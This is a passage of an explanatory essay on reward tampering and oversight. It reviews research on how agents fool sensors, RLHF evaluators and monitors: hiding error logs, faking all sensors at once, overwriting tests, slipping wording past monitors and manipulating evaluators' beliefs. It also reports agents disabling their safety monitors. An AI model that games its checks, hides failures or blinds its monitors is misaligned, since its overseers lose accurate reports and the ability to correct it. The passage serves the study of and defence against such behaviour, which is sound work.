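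| Text properties | Evidence probe | Below |
| Function correctness | The simplest baselines | Far below |

On the vault dataset, four methods beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues say in one passage that these methods come close to the ceiling and in another that they don't. In the post that accompanied *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, they conclude that no current technique performs nearly as well as training on the true outcomes.

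An AUROC of 0.93 still implies many errors. Suppose the scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that accepts 5% of the fakes would then accept only about 67% of the real successes. Out of 1,000 positives, 200 of them fake, it would accept 10 fakes and deny a reward for about 263 of the 800 real successes. The designer can set the cut-off without labels. Roger and colleagues did so by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to accept 5% of fakes and accepted 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe.

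The evidence probe assumes that disagreement between measurements indicates tampering. In the function dataset, the function that doubles its first input would fail the test 1 + 2 = 3 after passing the other two. This is the same pattern as the botched fake in the vault, but the cause is an ordinary bug. In the text-properties dataset, measurements can disagree by chance. The models were also worse at predicting the measurements in these two datasets, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 in the other two. A model that can't predict the measurements well may not represent the outcome that causes them.

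In the stories, probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. The evidence probe did better, but it failed on a version where each story came with statements about whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe could then learn to predict whether the auditor would notice something, which doesn't help detect a perfect fake. Training a whole new model on the same labels worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

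Exclusion fine-tuning may work for a different reason than its designers intended. A simpler version that used no untrusted positives scored 0.90 on the vault dataset, about the same as the full method.

These results show that both kinds of reward are limited in practice, because a designer without labelled fakes has no reliable way to select the classifier that extracts the true outcome, even when it is present. The record contains the outcome in the vault dataset, and the near-perfect ceiling for the stories shows that a model's internal state can contain it too. People who read the record may not be able to supply the labels either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors who spent 90 minutes on a full transcript separated sabotaged from honest work with an AUROC of only 0.59.

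### Detectors under pressure

The 2023 datasets are fixed, and the tampering in them comes from researchers' templates and prompts, not from an agent seeking reward. The scores therefore don't measure how well a detector works once it helps determine the reward.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a coding model that could overwrite its own tests, and penalised it whenever a probe or a second language model detected it doing so. The model still learned to cheat in most runs. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated detectors with random errors worked as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate, because their errors had no pattern for the model to exploit.

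Learning without labels is also still unreliable when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and others that use labels only for easier tasks. When the task was to classify political statements as true or false, most methods classified them by political leaning, which was more prominent in the language model. In a model trained to predict sensor readings, those readings could be prominent in the same way. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be if tampering were rare, and when the data included questions with no definite answer. Combining methods only partly helped.

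Like the 2023 task, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a trusted set and no labelled fakes. It estimates whether a new case engages the same internal mechanisms as the trusted cases by measuring how far the model's outputs on both depend on the same parameters. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* compares several anomaly detectors on 12 datasets and finds that those based on internal states are the most accurate, but that high accuracy on every dataset is hard to achieve. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor on one model that exploits its reward and one that doesn't, which provides the labels that the 2023 task lacks.

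### Whether more sensors help

Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to detect than most other things a model might know, provided there are several measurements. If an agent hacks only one of two cameras, their footage conflicts, whereas honest work that goes wrong usually leaves both showing the same bad outcome. When both cameras show a diamond, the diamond itself is normally the cause. An agent that tampers with both has to make them agree in some other way, and that difference might be visible in a model that predicts the footage.

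A simple calculation shows how much the number of sensors matters. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 only if all n sensors are positive. Honest work succeeds with probability q and always produces accurate readings. An agent that tampers instead fakes each sensor separately, with a probability f of success each time. Tampering then pays better as long as

fⁿ > q.

| How the agent tampers | Fools 3 sensors | Fools 10 sensors | Sensors needed to make honest work better, if q = 0.5 |
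|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, f = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Separately, f = 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 69 |
| All at once, with a 0.9 chance of success | 0.90 | 0.90 | No number is enough |

Extra sensors help only if each one must be faked separately. A delusion box defeats any number of sensors because one program can rewrite the whole observation. The vault dataset includes similar actions, such as replacing the entire vault with a fake that has the right properties.

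A skilled agent also leaves fewer botched attempts to learn from. With three sensors, separate attempts produce conflicting readings 27% of the time when f is 0.9, but only 3% of the time when f is 0.99. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering to provide more examples, or that developers could train a model to tamper in a safer test environment. Even with enough examples, conflicting readings don't show who caused them, so a method that penalises signs of tampering could also penalise an agent for defending its cameras against somebody else.

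Keeping one sensor out of the agent's reach prevents the agent from faking them all at once. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, withholds 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10 tests. A solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a withheld one counts as a possible hack. This check is imperfect because agents often combine a partly general solution with a hack and pass many of the withheld tests too. The benchmark therefore also checks for edited test files and uses language models as judges.

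The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions in training a coding model. The developers tested the model's submissions in a separate environment, so that changes it made to its own environment could not carry over directly. This removed one way the model could influence the test results, but it could still influence them through the submitted code. A second model therefore examined each passing submission along with the testing code, and any submission it judged to be a hack received a reward of zero.

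## The hidden error message: human evaluators who see only a log

People who judge an AI system's work take the place of the sensor and the scoring program, and they usually see only part of what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an example from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

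*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such mistakes in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of attempts by the agent, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. The implemented reward function therefore approximates the judgement of a person who looks at whatever evidence the attempt left behind. In the paper's setup, the agent sees the full state of the world but the evaluator sees only observations.

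### An installation that fails silently

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads a log, which by default contains a message whether the CUDA installation succeeds or fails. The agent can also add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that the log still shows a successful installation but not a failed one. The third option is to stop after installing the drivers.

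| What happens after the drivers are in place | What the log shows about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds, with either setting | A success message | 11 |
| The installation fails with ordinary settings | An error message | −4 |
| The installation fails with errors hidden | Nothing | −4 − r |
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 |

The number r measures how much the evaluator dislikes a hidden error. A log that shows nothing about CUDA could come from a hidden failure or from an agent that stopped. Let p_hide be the probability that the evaluator gives to the hidden failure. To the evaluator, such a log is then worth

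p_hide · (−4 − r) + (1 − p_hide) · 1 = 1 − p_hide(5 + r).

The general definition works the same way. Let s be a sequence of states, G(s) its true return and o(s) the sequence of observations it produces. The evaluator's belief B(s′ | o) is a probability distribution over the state sequences that might lie behind the observations o. The return as it looks to the evaluator is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

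summed over all state sequences s′. Two sequences that produce the same log always have the same G_obs, however much their true returns differ. The overestimation error of s is max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator chooses between two attempts with probabilities that depend only on the difference in apparent return. With unlimited comparisons, a learner can work out every such difference from how often each attempt is chosen. If the learner assumes the evaluator saw everything, it will mistake G_obs for the true return, up to a constant. It follows that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy is optimal according to RLHF if it maximises J_obs, its average apparent return (Proposition 4.1). Lang and colleagues regard their assumption about the evaluator as optimistic because real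 people are less consistent.

### How much suspicion keeps the agent honest

Attempting the installation with ordinary settings and attempting it with errors hidden both give a return of 11 if it succeeds. If it fails, the visible error is worth −4 to the evaluator and the silent log is worth 1 − p_hide(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore looks better when

p_hide < 5/(5 + r).

The result no longer depends on the probability of success. For r = 1, the evaluator must think a hidden failure is at least 83% likely before honest logging is rated higher than hiding errors. For r = 20, 20% is enough, because even a slight suspicion of such an unwelcome failure makes the silent log look bad.

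Suppose that half of all installations succeed and r = 1. The true average return is 3.5 with ordinary settings and 3.0 with errors hidden, but the evaluator sees something else:

| p_hide | Apparent return with errors hidden | Apparent return with ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices and computed the best policy for each. The policies switched from hiding errors to honest logging exactly where the formula predicts.

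Suspicion works here because the installation is worth attempting. If it succeeded only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, since an attempt with ordinary settings would average −2.5. But at p_hide = 0.9, the evaluator would estimate a return of −4.4 from the log of an agent that stopped there. The agent would get a better evaluation by attempting the installation anyway and leaving any errors visible, which shows that it isn't hiding one. At low values of p_hide, it would attempt the installation and hide the errors.

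No value of p_hide makes the agent stop. An attempt with hidden errors produces either the same log as stopping or a success message, so it looks better than stopping whenever success is possible. This includes success probabilities between 0 and 1/3, where stopping is actually best.

### Inflating results, or paying to look good

Both failures are defined relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's, and *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor ends up better informed about the past week, but they have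 no time left to discuss what to do next.

By Theorem 4.5, any policy that is optimal for appearances but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that is not also optimal for appearances. Like Proposition 4.1, the theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

The proof rests on one identity. For any policy, the apparent return minus the true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error:

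J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Let A be the policy with the highest apparent return and T the policy with the highest true return. A has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than T, so J_obs − J is larger for A. By the identity, E⁺ − E⁻ is also larger for A, so A must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower true return is overjustification. In the example with p_hide = 0.5, the policy that hides errors has an apparent return of 4.5, a true return of 3.0 and an overestimation error of 1.5.

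Neither definition requires an intent to mislead. An agent can satisfy the first one simply because training reinforced behavior that left a good-looking log.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the ordinary settings log only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A verbose setting also reports successes, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter, which lowers the reward by 1. If half the installations succeed, the true returns are 3 for ordinary settings, 2.5 for verbose ones and 1 for stopping after Python. When the log shows nothing about NumPy, the evaluator assigns probability p_default to its having been installed without a message.

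If the evaluator is trusting enough (p_default above 0.3), stopping after Python looks best, because the evaluator gives credit for a NumPy installation that never took place. Below 0.3, the agent uses the verbose setting to prove that it installed NumPy, even though nobody wanted the extra output and it lowers the reward. Ordinary settings are never best, because they produce either no output, just like stopping, or an error message.

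These results describe the policies that training would reach in the limit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives some evidence that actual training moves models in this direction. It compares models that believe their grader rewards completing the task with models that believe it rewards honesty. Early in reinforcement learning, the first group broke an explicit promise 40% of the time and the second group 24%. Later in training the gap was much wider, and the second group broke its promise only 9% of the time. The gap also widened in a task where the models could fabricate reports about a log.

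### Why a longer log would not help

The evaluator in these examples already judges the whole sequence of observations, so the reward depends on the full history except for the actions. A longer log would help only if it included something that differs between a hidden failure and stopping, as the agent's commands do. An evaluator who saw that the agent had suppressed errors, and saw no success message, would know that the installation had failed and would score it −4 − r. The guarantee for rewards based on the full record requires that the record include the actions and that the agent see no more than the record contains, and neither condition holds here.

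Lang and colleagues mention that an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows how the environment works and the agent's exact policy would never be fooled. If this evaluator knows that the agent always hides errors, a silent log can only mean failure, so the evaluator values it at −5 when r = 1. The average apparent return is then ½ · 11 + ½ · (−5) = 3, which is the true return. If the evaluator knows that the agent always stops, they value the same silent log at 1, which is also correct. Such an evaluator could even work out the average return from the policy alone.

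The correct score for the silent log is thus either −5 or 1, depending on the policy that produced it. A reward model gives the log only one score, and the agent then looks for the policy that benefits most from that score. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the evaluator knows the policy. An evaluator who knew that much about an agent would have little need to train it by feedback.

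They also describe a small world in which no feedback could lead the agent to take the best action, whatever the evaluator believes. The agent chooses among three actions. The third is the best, but it occasionally produces the outcome of the first. The second and third outcomes look identical to the evaluator. If the evaluator's choices favour that shared appearance, the agent takes the second action, which always produces it. If they favour the first outcome, the agent takes the first action.

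### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the learner knew how the evaluator interprets logs, it could attribute the feedback to the events the evaluator believed had happened. It would then treat praise for the robot hand in front of the ball as praise for grasping the ball. Lang and colleagues ask how much a learner could infer about the true return in this way, given unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's belief.

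Their Theorem 5.2 states that a return function fits all the evaluator's choices if and only if it has the form

true return + G′ + a constant,

where G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's belief after every possible log, and it must come from adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, and with it the best policy.

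For the NumPy task the ambiguity vanishes, and one can recover the returns by hand. Three logs have only one possible explanation each. Doing nothing is worth 0, a failed NumPy installation without Python is worth −1, and a failed one with Python is worth 0. Python must therefore add 1, and stopping after Python is worth 1. Suppose the evaluator scores the silent log at 5.5 and believes with probability 0.9 that NumPy is there. The quiet installation must then be worth

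(5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6,

which is the right answer.

The CUDA task remains dangerously ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same message with or without hidden errors. Suppose the evaluator believes that a quarter of the successes involved hidden errors. Adding 30 to the value of those successes and subtracting 10 from the others leaves the average unchanged, since 0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10. The evaluator's choices are therefore equally consistent with a return of 41 for a success with hidden errors and 1 for one without. A learner that settled on those values would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

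In experiments with a simulated evaluator and r = 1, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that took the evaluator's belief into account:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | p_hide = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Ordinary settings |
| CUDA, 10% | p_hide = 0.9 | Attempts with ordinary settings | Stops | Stops |
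| NumPy, 50% | p_default = 0.9 | Stops | Ordinary settings | Ordinary settings |
| NumPy, 50% | p_default = 0.1 | Verbose | Ordinary settings | Ordinary settings |

The belief-aware version was right in three of four cases, but they attribute its success in the second row to luck, because the ambiguity remained there too. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

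The learner will also never know the belief exactly. According to Theorem 5.4, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that the ambiguity has vanished. If the learner in the NumPy task assumes 0.85 instead of 0.9, it infers a value of 6.3 instead of 6. If the true belief is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.08, it infers 7.25 instead of 6. The second error is larger because the evaluator thinks a silent log is unlikely to mean a successful installation, so the score carries little information about the value of a successful installation.

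Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of a few features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" and "the arm hit the table", because no real person holds a probability distribution over every sequence of states a computer might pass through. The evaluator's score is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. If one clip seems to show only a grasp and scores 5, and another seems to show a grasp and a collision and scores 2, a collision is worth −3. But if every apparent grasp came with an apparent collision, no one could work out the two values separately from the scores. The ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the available clips vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

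Their theory can use a model of the evaluator that lacks the evaluator's exact features, as long as it can express every return function, and the matching feedback, that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, whose internal features might translate into human ones, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

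### When a helpful assistant hides information

The agents discussed so far hide information because they gain from the evaluator's mistakes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant without this motive. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, which only the person knows. The reward depends on what the two achieve, and the person's approval of a log adds no reward by itself.

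This removes the reason to hide errors. In their first example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where logging is off. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it, and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and both get 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on and reveals its failures.

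Emmons and colleagues call an action interfering if it gives the person less information about the world than another action with otherwise identical effects. They prove that an assistant never needs such actions if it has no knowledge that the person lacks and both play optimally. An assistant with private knowledge may need them. Suppose a person asks for a list of CUDA versions and picks one to install, but only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software. If five are available and two are compatible, a random pick succeeds 40% of the time, but it always succeeds if the assistant removes the three incompatible versions from the list.

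How much a person learns from the shortened list depends on whether they know the assistant's policy. Someone who knows nothing about the assistant's habits learns less from it than from the full list, but someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in that sense.

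If the assistant could send messages freely, it would also not need to shorten the list, because it could say which versions work. But Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

Two other motives for interference come from the person's limits. An assistant may want to learn a preference that the person's ordinary choices don't reveal, so it presents two similar computers as if they were different and watches which one the person picks. It may also hide details to simplify a decision. In one example, a person chooses between two settings of a command. The worse setting is worth 0, the better is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the person makes more mistakes when the difference is small. The person averages 3.86 with a full manual page that gives the exact values, but 3.93 with a short summary that identifies only the better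 setting, because the summary hides when the difference is small.

In a simulation with five products, the assistant and the person each knew something different about a product's quality, and the assistant could hide products' details from the person. When the assistant had no private knowledge, hiding anything lowered the reward. The more the assistant knew, the more worthwhile hiding became, until it destroyed too much of what the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect choosing for the person.

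A rule that penalises all interference would therefore stop some useful filtering as well as tampering. But these results depend on the assistant already sharing the person's goals. An agent trained on a person's approval of logs has different goals, so preventing it from tampering may be worth losing some helpful filtering.

### A monitor that reads the full record

Instead of modelling what the evaluator believes, a designer can give the full record to a second system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, set this up as a game. The agent earns a reward from an evaluator who sees only part of its work. A monitor reads everything the agent did and writes a critique, which either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that there was none. A fixed verifier then gives the critique a score V:

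- +c if it correctly exposes a deception
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was none
- −c if it is wrong or unsupported

The monitor earns V, and the agent earns its observed reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

If the verifier is perfect, the monitor does best by reporting truthfully. If the penalty also exceeds any gain a policy gets from the evaluator's errors, and some truly optimal policy is honest, then every equilibrium of the game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The verifier can make mistakes as long as its expected score for any critique is off by less than c/2. A correct critique should score at least c higher than a wrong one, so errors that small can't change which scores higher. The penalty condition must then be somewhat stricter.

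In practice all three are language models. The monitor has to name the suspicious behaviour, cite evidence and explain how the two are connected. A simple text search rejects quotations that are not in the record, and the verifier judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. Li and colleagues train the monitor along with the agent, so that the monitor can keep up with new ways of cheating.

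They tested the method in three settings. In role-play, the agent has a bad motive or a past mistake that only it knows about, and a user questions it. In the other two, it answers questions by searching or shops online, and it can use forbidden tools that make the job easier. These are the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Deceptive replies in role-play | Questions answered without the forbidden tool | Purchases made without forbidden tools |
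|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Critique monitor, not trained | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Critique monitor, trained | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| Smaller critique monitor, trained | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

With the monitor that gives a verdict, deception fell at first, then rose sharply once the agent found wording that got past the monitor. A trained monitor with 3 billion parameters controlled the agent as well as a monitor the same size as the agent.

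Li and colleagues report average gains over the best competing method of 26.0 percentage points in role-play and 39.8 in shopping, but most of this comes from two smaller agents. For Qwen3-8B, the gains are 10.9 points in role-play and 5.4 in shopping, and the role-play gain is uncertain because the scores vary so widely. The theorem requires the verifier's error to stay below c/2 for every record and critique, but the estimate of 0.18c is based on average rates of wrong decisions. Training will push an agent toward any exceptions that the average hides.

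The design depends on a monitor that the agent can't blind. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them. This was not reward-input tampering, because a safety monitor of this kind is not the input to a reward.

### Changing the evaluator's mind

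In Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator interprets logs in a fixed way, and the agent can only choose which log to produce. An agent that talks to its evaluator might change that interpretation. In the CUDA example with p_hide = 0.9, honest logging is the agent's best policy, with an apparent return of 3.5. If the agent could first lower p_hide to 0.5 by convincing the evaluator that silent logs are usually harmless, it could hide its errors and get an apparent return of 4.5.

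A causal influence diagram can represent this with a node for the evaluator's beliefs, an arrow from the agent's action to that node, and an arrow from the node to the reward function that the evaluator wants. Several remedies for reward-function tampering do worse in this diagram. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that people may later replace that function, may have a reason to manipulate them. For example, an AI system that runs a company for profit might give the shareholders false data about emissions so that they never ask it to accept lower profits for the sake of the climate. If the system plans as though its reward function will never change, it no longer has this reason, but its behaviour may shift abruptly when the shareholders change the function.

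An agent that treats feedback as evidence about what people want has no reason to corrupt that evidence if people's wishes are fixed. If the agent can change those wishes, it gains by making them easier to satisfy. Rewarding it according to what people would have wanted under some harmless policy would remove this incentive. But this would require a model of how people's beliefs change, and collecting the data for that model might require manipulating people.

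Designers can also break the path during training. If evaluators' feedback on one agent's work trains only a new agent, the first agent gains nothing by persuading them. The persuasion can still do damage, because an evaluator who has learned to trust logs without error messages will reward the new agent for producing them.
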